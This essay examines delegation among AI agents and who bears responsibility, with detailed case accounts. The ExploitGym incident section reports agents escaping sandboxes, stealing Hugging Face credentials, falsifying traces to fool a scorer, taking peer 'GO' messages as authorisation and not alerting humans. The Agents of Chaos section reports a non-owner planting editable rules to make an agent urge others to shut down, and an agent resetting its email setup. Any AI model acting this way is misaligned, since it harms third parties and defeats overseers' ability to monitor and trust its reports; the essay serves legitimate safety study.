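# Peer-to-peer delegation among AI agents and the attribution of responsibility in multi-agent systems

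## What it means for AI agents to delegate, and for someone to be responsible

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools or messages. Most current agents run on a large language model. Agents increasingly pass parts of their work to other agents, which may pass on parts in turn. This is called peer-to-peer delegation when any agent may give tasks to any other, with no fixed superior. As in governments and large firms, when many parties each do a small part and the outcome is bad, it is hard to work out who should be held responsible. With AI agents, the whole sequence can take seconds, and the agents may belong to companies that have never dealt with one another.

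An agent delegates when it gives another agent a task and some authority to carry it out. The agent that gives the task is the delegator, and the agent that takes it on is the delegatee. Each agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal.

### How delegating differs from calling a tool

An agent that calls a tool, such as a calculator or a stock database, sends an input in a fixed format and gets back an output in a fixed format. The calling agent decides what to make of the output. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) contrast this with delegation, using the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The manager's agent reads the restaurant's inventory through a tool, then asks a supplier's agent to source the ingredient. The supplier's agent may take several turns, ask for more information, or, if the item is out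 of stock, propose a substitute that the request didn't specify. Jones and Blount add that whether a system is a tool or a delegatee depends on the interaction, not on the system's code, so the same system may be a tool for one caller and a delegatee for another.

Unlike the inventory database, the supplier's agent has discretion. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi defined discretion over a task as having some decision about it left to the delegatee. They placed tasks on a scale from "close" to "open" delegation. In close delegation, the delegator specifies everything and expects only execution. In open delegation, the delegator may specify only a result, leaving the delegatee to find a plan and choose between alternatives. Delegators do this partly because they lack the local, up-to-date knowledge that a full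 specification would need. Falcone and Castelfranchi also held that some openness always remains, since an autonomous agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. The difference between a tool and a delegatee is therefore a matter of degree, and a fully specified payment order falls close to the line between them.

Delegation also transfers authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes it from merely splitting up a task because the delegator assigns authority and responsibility along with the work, and somebody must then account for the outcome. A purchasing agent with a budget, unlike a price database, can commit its principal's money. Norman and Reed (2009) built a formal semantics of delegation around the transfer of responsibility. How much responsibility transfers is debatable. A manager who gives a job to a subordinate normally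 still has to answer for choosing that subordinate, and it isn't obvious why software should change this.

A delegatee with enough discretion can hand part of its task to another agent, which is called sub-delegation. The path from the first request to the agent that finally acts is a delegation chain, written A → B → C. Tomašev and colleagues worry about long chains. They borrow the idea of a zone of indifference from organisation theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without examining them. They argue that safety training and system instructions create such a zone in current AI systems, within which the model complies with any request that breaks no hard rule. A small mismatch with what the first delegator wanted can then pass down the chain, with each agent acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". They argue by analogy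 with human organisations and do not measure how often this happens.

Whether anyone catches the mismatch depends on who checks the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four options: the delegator checks it, leaves the check to the delegatee, assigns it to a third agent, or forgoes it. This choice can be implicit in the agents' roles or earlier dealings, and it recurs at every link in a chain of delegation.

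### Orchestrators and meshes

Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to others. Engineers at the cloud data company Eon describe one in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. Their assistant, Buzz, answers questions using a company's cloud inventory, customer records, support desk and call transcripts. A root agent picks a specialist, hands the question over and assembles the reply. About twenty of the specialists run inside the same service. Within that service, one company controls every part and can in principle keep a complete trace, the recorded sequence of messages and actions in one run.

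An agent mesh is a changing network of agents that find one another at run time and delegate as peers, with no central agent assigning the work. Eon's system, Buzz, moved partway toward this design to include agents built by a customer's own staff, on frameworks Eon does not run and from source code Eon will never see. A customer can attach such an agent without Eon shipping any new code. But the root agent still assigns the work, so Buzz remains an orchestrator with outside agents attached.

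Computer scientists worked out how peers could share tasks long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of processors (nodes) with no central control or central data store. A node with a task to delegate broadcasts an announcement containing a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the form a bid should take and a deadline. Idle nodes rank the announcements they receive and bid on one that suits them. The announcing node acts as manager and awards the contract to the bidder or bidders it ranks highest. The contractor does the work and sends back interim or final reports. If the manager terminates the contract early, the contractor stops work and ends any subcontracts it has let.

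No node in this scheme is permanently a manager. A contractor may split its task, announce the pieces and become the manager of those new contracts while it remains the contractor under the old one. Peers therefore still form hierarchies, but each lasts only as long as its contract. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again, and a new node can join by listening for announcements and bidding. Smith tested the protocol in simulation, where the nodes shared a common language and all served one problem solver, so the question of who would lose money on a bad contract could not arise.

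### One exchange in a mesh, step by step

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) supports exchanges of this kind between agents from different makers. Google announced it in April 2025 and in June donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describe an exchange that runs roughly as follows.

1. **Advertise a skill.** An agent publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file at a standard web address. The card lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how a caller must prove its identity.
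2. **Find a peer.** An agent with a task to place, the client, fetches the card from that address, from a registry or from its own settings. A2A prescribes no single global registry.
3. **Send the task.** The client authenticates itself and sends a message. The other agent, the remote agent, either answers at once or opens a task with its own identifier. It can pause the task to ask for more information or for authorisation.
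4. **Return the result.** The output comes back as an "artifact", for instance a document or a block of structured data.
5. **Dissolve the link.** The task ends in one of four final states: completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A further message to a closed task produces an error, and the client has to start a new one. Unless the two agents reuse an identifier that groups related tasks into one conversation, nothing in the protocol ties them together any longer.

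In Smith's normal procedure, nodes with tasks advertise them and workers bid. A2A is closer to the variant Smith proposed for busy networks, in which idle nodes announce that they are free.

The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque. Ghumare explains that the client gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. The client may therefore never learn whether that agent did the work itself or delegated it to another. Eon's engineers also found that A2A has no standard place to state on whose behalf a question is asked, and that it carries too little provenance (information about where an answer came from) for a second person to check the answer. They worked around the first problem by putting the user's identity in the conversation identifier, which works because Eon owns both ends. In a chain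 that crosses several companies, the first principal and the last agent may not know each other's identity.

Version 1.0 of A2A, the first stable specification, dates from 12 March 2026. By November the stable release was 1.0.1, version 1.1 was a release candidate, and the project had moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that also hosts the leading standard for connecting agents to tools. It is less clear how much A2A is used. The A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports over 150 backing organisations and native support in the clouds of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) names working deployments, including Huawei's assistant Celia, which hands long-running tasks to agents inside apps. However, Rijo counts only five users among 22 AI firms, and the software developer Dougherty (2026), in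 *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, writes that usage remains low and that the most advanced multi-agent work still happens on a single machine.

These accounts can all be true. Backing a standard takes little effort, and Eon's and Huawei's deployments both have one assistant at the centre. Open meshes, in which agents of unconnected companies find and delegate work to one another, are probably still rare, though the protocol allows them.

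### When a network acts as one system

Three signs suggest that a group of agents is acting as one system and not just exchanging messages: the agents divide the labour, share information, and together reach results that none could reach alone. Smith's account of distributed problem solving contains all three. The nodes cooperate because none has enough information to solve the whole problem, so they must pool what they have. In Smith's example, a network maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes have sensors but little processing power, and others have processing power but no sensors, so they can produce the map only by working together.

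The signs are matters of degree. Twenty copies of an agent that each search a twentieth of a database divide the labour, but one copy could have done the job given more time. The signs also don't require a shared goal or a member that understands the whole. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a delegatee may not know the rest of the delegator's plan, and the delegator may not know how the delegatee carries out its part. The two can then collaborate in a plan "that nobody knows fully", even though at least one agent knows each piece. This matters for responsibility because the knowledge needed to foresee a bad outcome may be spread across the network, with no single member having all of it.

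### Four senses of "responsible"

People arguing about AI agents often switch between different meanings of "responsibility". *Causal responsibility* means having made a difference to an outcome, whether or not anyone is to blame, as a storm can for a shipwreck. *Accountability* is the duty to explain an outcome and answer for it. A hospital director may owe patients an explanation for an error by a nurse the director has never met. *Liability* is the legal or contractual duty to bear a loss. *Moral blame* is the judgement that someone did wrong and deserves reproach. It normally presupposes that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have done otherwise.

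A party can bear one kind of responsibility without the others. An insurer can be liable for a fire it did not cause, and a driver whose brakes fail without warning may injure someone without deserving any blame. An AI agent can make a difference to an outcome, and its trace can help people explain what happened, but software has no assets to pay with, and philosophers disagree about whether any present system could deserve blame. Liability must therefore fall on some person or organisation. In a long chain of delegation, that could be the principals, the companies that run the agents or the developers who built them.

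The political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson proposed holding individuals responsible for their own contributions. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known or controlled little, and blaming the whole group, because some members could have prevented the harm and others could not. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing, where a single product may contain the work of many programmers and several companies. Tomašev and colleagues see the same problem in AI delegation. They write that unless a framework ties authority to responsibility, diffusion of responsibility "obscures the locus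 of moral and legal culpability". Formal work has since distinguished a responsibility gap, where no single party meets the conditions for responsibility, from responsibility diffusion, where more than one does.

### The glove order

In a hypothetical case, a clinic's agent, A, asks agent B to restock gloves. B asks agent C to count the stock and report how many boxes the clinic needs, and it asks agent D to pay. A different organisation runs each agent. The clinic needs 40 boxes, but C reports 400. B has a procedure for comparing an order with past orders, but skips it this time. D pays for 400 boxes as instructed. At $10 a box, the clinic spends $4,000 on gloves when it needed only $400 worth. If the 360 surplus boxes are worthless to the clinic, it loses $3,600.

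The agents in the two delegation chains, A → B → C and A → B → D, have very different amounts of discretion. A has named a result and left the plan to B, which is open delegation, while D has received a nearly fully specified instruction. The network also shows modest signs of being a single system. C, which can count the stock, cannot pay, and D, which can pay, does not know what is on the shelves, so the order goes through only because B connects them. B's organisation is also the only one of the four with messages to and from all the others. C's operator can produce a record of a count and D's a record of an instruction to pay, but the clinic may hold only its original request and a notice that the task is complete.

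## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: 1,200 agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike in the glove order, one company ran every agent, and no person had asked any of them to delegate.

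Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI published the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

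### How the agents found one another

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with some of its usual safeguards off to measure what its models could do. Each agent received a piece of software with a known vulnerability and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. Tens of thousands of agents worked in parallel. Each had its own sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to have no link to the internet or to the other agents.

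ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks have no solution, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, and that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the discussion. OpenAI's models rarely gave up, so an agent with an impossible task and days of computing time kept searching its surroundings for another way to score.

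Every sandbox could reach a shared service for installing software, and some agents worked out how to leave notes there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task concluded that the task was impossible and asked for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had started a separate message board about five hours earlier, but it got far less traffic, and PHASEONE10841 did not know about it.

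METR sorted about 70,000 messages by their opening words. Slightly over half shared information or ideas, and 27% asked a question or made a request. Only about 5% were explicit coordination, such as claiming a task or telling others to wait. The boundaries between these categories are rough, since an agent could easily phrase an order as a request.

Within hours, the agents could work out the flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Although the agents had different tasks, one that found a way to deceive the scorer would help all the others. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

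### Who gave work to whom

Some agents with the same task formed teams with their "exact duplicates". The most consequential pairing began about ten hours after the first message, when a new agent introduced itself to PHASEONE10841. The new agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name, had the same task and a much larger computing budget. It asked for PHASEONE10841's notes. PHASEONE10841 posted them in full, reasoning that the newcomer "can take over research", and continued with its own work for some hours.

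PHASEONE[big] became the main coordinator. It wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. METR estimates that it sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July, and roughly 10% over the periods when it was active.

The agents that took on this work often delegated parts of it to other agents. For example, PHASEONE[big] would tell a long-running agent to act as a recruiter, and the recruiter would persuade agents near the end of their budgets to volunteer for risky experiments. METR picked 30 runs at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

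These figures show no single agent in charge of the network. In July, before the reports came out, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) included the question of whether "the top-level agent" had known about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its values. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had also thought one agent might have spawned several subagents, but she found 1,200 completely separate agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) overstates the position of PHASEONE[big] by calling it "the new boss". Other agents sent about nine in ten assignments even while it was active, and it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. After making a breakthrough on 11 July, an agent called JAN183411 took on that role,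 along with several others.

Delegation also explains only part of the attack. METR had AI agents tag the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the tags in detail. Most of these agents seem to have read that others had found something useful and decided to join in. A record of assignments alone would therefore leave out much of how the group came to act together.

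### Rules and borrowed authority

The agents developed conventions for managing what they shared. They used HOLD to ask others to pause or leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to call off an activity. An "owner" was in charge of a piece of work or a shared resource. No agent could enforce these conventions, but many complied. When JAN183411 asked the group to hold while it prepared a step in the attack, another agent reasoned that it should respect the hold and wait for a "GO".

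Agents did not always comply. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when it received none. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that a peer had ignored its group's requests to pause and was blocking the group's queue.

The rules could also restrain the group. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Agent 38148c, which had found the stolen credentials that made the attack possible, vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

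More often, a peer's approval led an agent to do something it had held back from. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its instructions covered only its assigned target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned that "GO authorization" had arrived, and carried on. No one on the board had the authority to approve this use of Hugging Face's servers. In ordinary delegation, authority passes down from a principal who has it, but these agents treated agreement among themselves as a substitute. METR found that some agents took their concerns to the board when they might have told a human. Its search found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did.

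By 13 July the agents also had trouble telling who had sent a message, because anyone could post under any name. One agent said it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but not that the sender had any right to give the order. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

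### Members that risked their own task

Some experiments needed an agent willing to risk ruining its own run. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or considered themselves "poisoned". A poisoned agent had already seen its flag by a route it thought the scorer would punish, so it put its chances of passing near zero.

One such agent still had a very large budget. Others urged it to give up its run for an experiment, and it eventually reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR did not learn how the experiment went. Another agent promised to run a test, then tried to delay it by two hours. A peer told it that the information would "save hundreds" and asked it to keep its promise. The agent seems to have given in, though METR could not confirm this.

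At least some of the losses were real. On 9 July an agent called 53927 agreed to try something that might crash its run. It announced the test, and its trace ends there. Within minutes the other agents were warning one another not to repeat it.

Cotra regards this "peer altruism" as one of the biggest surprises of the investigation. It had limits. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment prepared to run a version itself, then cancelled minutes before finishing because the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit. The poisoned agents also thought they were sacrificing little, but they were wrong. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so each of them could have passed by submitting the one it had.

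### Whether the network was one system

The network clearly shows two of the three signs of a single system, division of labour and information sharing. During the attack, agents specialised in "lanes", with some searching for credentials while others looked for weaknesses or coordinated. They also traded files and built common tools. There was a good deal of duplicated and conflicting work, but that is true of many human organisations.

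It is harder to establish that the agents together reached results that none could have reached alone. METR believes that they did, and that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably have missed several of their milestones. Its best argument is that a lone agent can never learn what the scorer does after receiving an answer, because the agent stops running when it submits one. In the network, an agent could arrange for that information to reach the others after its own run had ended. At least one did so, with help from about half a dozen peers, and later agents built on what it found.

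That argument covers only one kind of result. For the others, METR had no comparison with a single agent given the same total computing time, and it acknowledges that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped them. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer. OpenAI notes that the effort also did not improve their scores, because the check they were trying to defeat did not exist.

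The false belief about the scorer is a sign of how much the agents had come to depend on one another. It spread through the board, gave hundreds of agents a common purpose, and apparently lasted through days of work, even though agents could have tested it by submitting a flag. So the group could act as one system without any member correctly understanding its situation.

METR relied on AI agents to read most of the traces, and it warns that their summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the behaviour was. The message counts are fairly robust to this problem, but the stories of leadership and sacrifice are less so, because an AI model selected many of them and the investigators could not always read enough of the trace to check.

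### What the losses of 12 July can show

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The eleven agents that METR classed as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that day. METR does not know why, but it suspects that an external process killed the agents, because so many stopped together and none had discussed running out of budget. It did not examine the ends of the traces to confirm this.

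Activity on the board then fell sharply. This doesn't show that the network depended on its coordinators, because the same event also removed many ordinary members, and fewer agents will send fewer messages whatever their roles. The attack had also produced nothing useful about the scorer, which gave the survivors less reason to continue. Then, on 13 July, Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. Testing whether coordinators matter would require removing only them and comparing what each survivor achieved with what agents achieved in a similar network left intact. Experimenters can do this in a controlled setting, but nobody did it here.

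The event suggests that the attack could continue without those eleven agents. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents collected more Hugging Face credentials on the afternoon of 12 July and copied private source code early the next morning. METR also found a new coordinator, CDA23, directing work on 13 July. The remaining agents still had the board, with its notes and tools, so they could pick up work that others had started.

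A smaller episode shows how this kind of replacement, or failover, happened. One team had a rule that only the "owner" of a shared file, agent B, could write to it. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. Agent D had a copy, but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what a teammate had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed it. B later returned and thanked D for taking over. D could replace B because it had a copy of the file and a precedent to follow, and because the others could see what it was doing.

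Removing every agent did not end the behaviour for long either. OpenAI had rebuilt the software service on 6 July after an outage, which wiped an earlier message board. By 8 July new agents had created another, using a different method. OpenAI attributes this partly to training, where the research model behind most of the incident had sometimes benefited from improvising ways to communicate. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the service. A plan to stop such a network by removing agents would therefore also have to address the records they leave and the habits their successors learned in training.

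### Two investigations of the same events

METR and OpenAI agree on the main sequence of events, but they explain different things.

| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | How agents worked together, and the reasons they gave | How the intrusion happened, and what in training and safeguards contributed |
| Main data | Over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 traces | Traces from the evaluation, plus a review of past training and evaluation runs |
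| Usual actor | A named agent, such as 38148c | A model, or an unnamed agent running on it |
| Left out | Origins in training, OpenAI's response, and events after 13 July | Most of the delegation between agents |

OpenAI and METR explain different parts of the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. OpenAI reports that at 09:41 UTC an agent running on the research model found 14 valid credentials and shared them. METR identifies the agent as 38148c but counts only two working credentials. It also reconstructs some of the delegation chain, reporting that PHASEONE10841 had started the search a day earlier by asking the board for credentials, and that 38148c probably took its order from an agent called MARB051. OpenAI explains why a model might look for credentials at all. It found that training had rewarded some runs for probing their surroundings and cheating, and that such behaviour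 became more common as training went on.

The two accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack mostly as an attempt to find solutions. In METR's analysis, about 60% of the agents that joined in the busiest hour were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' traces. METR says the two motives were often hard to separate.

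METR attributed messages by searching the traces for the action that had produced them. Out of 100 randomly chosen messages, it found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of six more. This required nearly complete data. On an earlier visit, with only about 285 traces, the investigators could find the author of just three out of 15 messages about the attack. An investigator with access to only one of the companies in a real agent mesh would probably have a success rate closer to that of the earlier visit.

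Tracing a message to its author does not show how much the message mattered. METR had an AI model rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much each important message changed what its reader did. The ratings give some idea of influence, but they are a model's judgement about a trace, not a test of what the reader would have done without the message.

The investigation had serious limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and agreed a list of seven questions with them. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators could not run the research model, so they could not replay an episode with one message changed. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly on having agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol read the traces. These agents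 made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as missing a large amount of data for a chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR saw no sign that it lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter argued that this method would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together. Another objected to calling the investigation independent because OpenAI controlled access and redactions. Both criticisms seem fair, though outsiders would have had much less to compare if OpenAI had written the second account too.

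### When agents alter the record

The agents expected the scorer to read their traces, so many looked for ways to falsify them. METR found clear evidence of success in at least 96 of them, about 7% of those it evaluated. The falsified parts show an agent doing one thing when something else happened. In the glove order, this would be a record of B comparing the order with past orders when B had skipped the comparison.

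All the alterations METR found were small tests and easy to spot. Making them also required preparatory steps that remained visible in the agent's trace. But METR's search missed some known cases, including one by PHASEONE10841, and a more careful alteration would have been harder to detect. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR, however, writes that the agents altered outputs in the traces it received from OpenAI. Both statements could be true if they concern different logs, but neither report reconciles them.

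When the agents reasoned about tampering, they focused almost entirely on the automated scorer, and METR found little sign that they wanted to mislead human investigators. But a false entry can lead investigators to blame the wrong agent whatever the motive behind it. Ordinary faults also left gaps in the record. Some sandboxes reset and lost recent activity, and one agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

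METR could partly compensate because it had two sets of records, the message board and the agents' traces. If a message appeared on the board but not in its apparent author's trace, the investigators knew that something was missing. The board could also have been altered, because agents had gained administrator access by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed, and it thinks it unlikely that they changed the board much. Comparing records works best when the agents cannot write to at least one of them.

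### Blaming one copy among many

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. "An agent" here means one run of a model, with its own task, budget and trace. METR at first doubted whether each name on the board belonged to a single run, but later found that it usually did. It therefore makes sense to say that 38148c, not JAN183411, found the credentials, but this doesn't settle whether it makes sense to hold 38148c responsible for the attack.

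The counterfactual test suggests that any one copy may have mattered very little. If, for illustration, each of 700 copies had an independent 1% chance of finding working credentials, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%, and removing any single agent would barely change it. In the incident itself, copies arrived at the same idea separately several times. Agents founded two message boards within hours of each other, and two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. At least three agents appear to have altered their traces before the technique that spread through the board had appeared.

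Influence is also harder to trace between copies of a model than between people. Two copies may do the same unusual thing because they share the same training, so the similarity is weaker evidence that one influenced the other. To show that a message influenced the second agent, an investigator needs evidence that the agent read it and changed course.

But copies of a model can differ. Run 38148c found the credentials and, some 19 hours later, the first way into Hugging Face's systems, so what an agent has already learned in its run may matter. Some agents read about the attack and refused to join, and one called it "clearly unethical". If the same model can attack in one run and refuse in another, comparing the two may show which messages or circumstances led to each choice. Blaming a run achieves little, since the run is over and cannot compensate anyone, but studying it can help to prevent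 a repeat.

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and began changing its training, sandboxes and monitoring. This response treats the model as at fault, and it stops the runs that refused along with those that attacked. It also implies that OpenAI is responsible, because OpenAI trained the model, set it impossible tasks and ran it without the usual safeguards. When one company runs all the agents, an injured party such as Hugging Face has less need to know which agent did what. If one firm had run B, C and D in the glove order, the clinic could have complained to that firm without first establishing whether C's miscount or B's skipped check was more serious.

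The problem of many hands also arose among OpenAI's staff, because some people knew about the agents' message board and others had the authority to act on that knowledge. OpenAI reports that an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to ExploitGym agents with an improvised message board, and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Yet on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate that the board existed or why it mattered, and the evaluations resumed two days later.

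The counterfactual test gives a clearer result here than for any single agent. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June somebody received one and let the evaluation continue.

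## Agents of Chaos: live agents that change one another's behaviour

Agents can change what other agents do without delegating anything. An agent may act differently after reading a peer's warning or seeing how a peer got past an obstacle. Many of the agents in the OpenAI incident seem to have joined the attack this way. In February 2026, a team led from Northeastern University watched six live agents influence one another, and in November Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested the same kind of influence in controlled experiments.

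### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial of agents running on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, an email account, access to the chat platform Discord and an unrestricted command line. Each could also edit the text files that held its memory and operating instructions.

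An agent's "owner" was the person who set it up and controlled its permissions. The *Agents of Chaos* project page lists the owners by first name.

| Agents | Model | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and Flux | Kimi K2.5 | Chris |
| Doug and Mira | Claude Opus 4.6 | Andy |
| Jarvis | Kimi K2.5 | "Danny", an invented persona |
| Quinn | Kimi K2.5 | Avery |

Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and the team encouraged the researchers to try to break things. Humans started most of what the agents did. The agents could schedule their own work but rarely did so unless an owner told them to.

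The team wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate how often they do. The paper presents eleven main cases, most of them failures, and five more in which the researchers' attempts did not go as planned. It leaves out other unsuccessful attempts, so the ratio of failures to successes means very little.

The team later used an AI coding agent to compare the paper with the agents' logs, and the revised online version corrects several details. Doug and Mira supplied redacted versions of their own logs for this comparison, so some of the evidence about them came from the agents themselves, though the Discord messages provide a partial check.

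### Three exchanges between agents

The clearest case of one agent influencing another was harmless. Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers, and the researchers prompted it to teach Mira. Andy owned both agents, but their machines differed, and Doug's first instructions failed on Mira's, which had no browser. After Mira reported the problem, Doug suggested another address for the paper, and Mira's next attempt worked. Doug had no authority over Mira and gave it no task, but Mira would probably not have tried that address without Doug's message.

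On 3 February, Natalie Shapira, the paper's lead author, separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. She owned neither agent. Doug refused and Mira complied. Andy then reminded both agents to check their email, and they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that Shapira was making the same requests of both of them to probe their systems. Mira asked Andy for guidance, then accepted Doug's view and announced that it would stop complying with such requests.

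The original paper treats this as two agents agreeing on a safer policy. In the revised version, Shapira and colleagues add "Kindof" to the heading because they could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files. Doug's warning changed what Mira said it would do, but nobody knows whether it would have changed its later behaviour.

In the third exchange, on 8 February, a non-owner told Ash and Flux, both Chris's agents, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Each reply triggered another for about an hour. The two agents then designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested, and Flux set up a recurring job, with no end date, to check for messages from Ash. They eventually stopped their recurring jobs themselves. The original paper had reported that the conversation lasted at least nine days.

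The non-owner set up this exchange to reproduce an earlier accident. In that accident, a person had kept the agents' conversation going by prompting them every few messages to write more. Chris, an owner who was watching live, wrongly concluded that the agents were stuck in an endless loop and shut Flux down.

### Who could answer for the outcome

Shapira and colleagues base their argument about responsibility on a case in which only one agent acted. Natalie Shapira asked the agent Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so, with her approval, it reset its whole local email setup. Chris had to reinstall the setup, and the email was still on the provider's server.

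*Agents of Chaos* names five parties that might have been at fault: the non-owner who made the request, the agent that carried it out, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers of the framework, and the company that trained the model. Elsewhere it adds the organisation that deploys the agent. It does not choose between them, and concludes that responsibility in such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs".

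The episodes support only part of this. Causal responsibility was usually easy to establish, because the logs record who made the request, which agent acted and who owned that agent. Chris's mistake about the loop was an exception, but the team discovered it. Tracing the cause would be harder in a network of agents from several companies, which the trial did not include.

The episodes better support the claim that several parties can share responsibility for one act. In another case, Negev, a researcher who did not own Ash, persuaded it to adopt written rules that Negev could edit. Negev later added an instruction to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused such additions about half the time, but complied after Negev reworded them. It emailed Flux to try to make it shut down, and shared the rules with Jarvis. Negev wanted this, Ash was able to refuse, and Chris had left Ash open to instructions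 from people who did not own it. Any of the three could have prevented the email. The paper doesn't report that Flux shut down or that Jarvis followed the rules, so the case shows only an attempt to influence other agents.

*Agents of Chaos* discusses whether the framework's developers were at fault for giving Ash unrestricted access. The case against them looks weaker because the revised version says that this access departed from OpenClaw's default settings. The setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice that its agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to their chat channels. Whatever legal duties developers may have, the team that deployed the agents had more to do with this failure.

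"Agents of Chaos" uses "responsibility" to mean human and institutional accountability. Under that definition, the agent Ash can be part of the explanation for the outcome but cannot answer for it. Negev and Natalie Shapira triggered the harm, but they had been invited to look for weaknesses. Blaming them as one would blame a real attacker would make little sense, so the trial can't establish how much blame a real attacker would deserve.

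### What controlled experiments add

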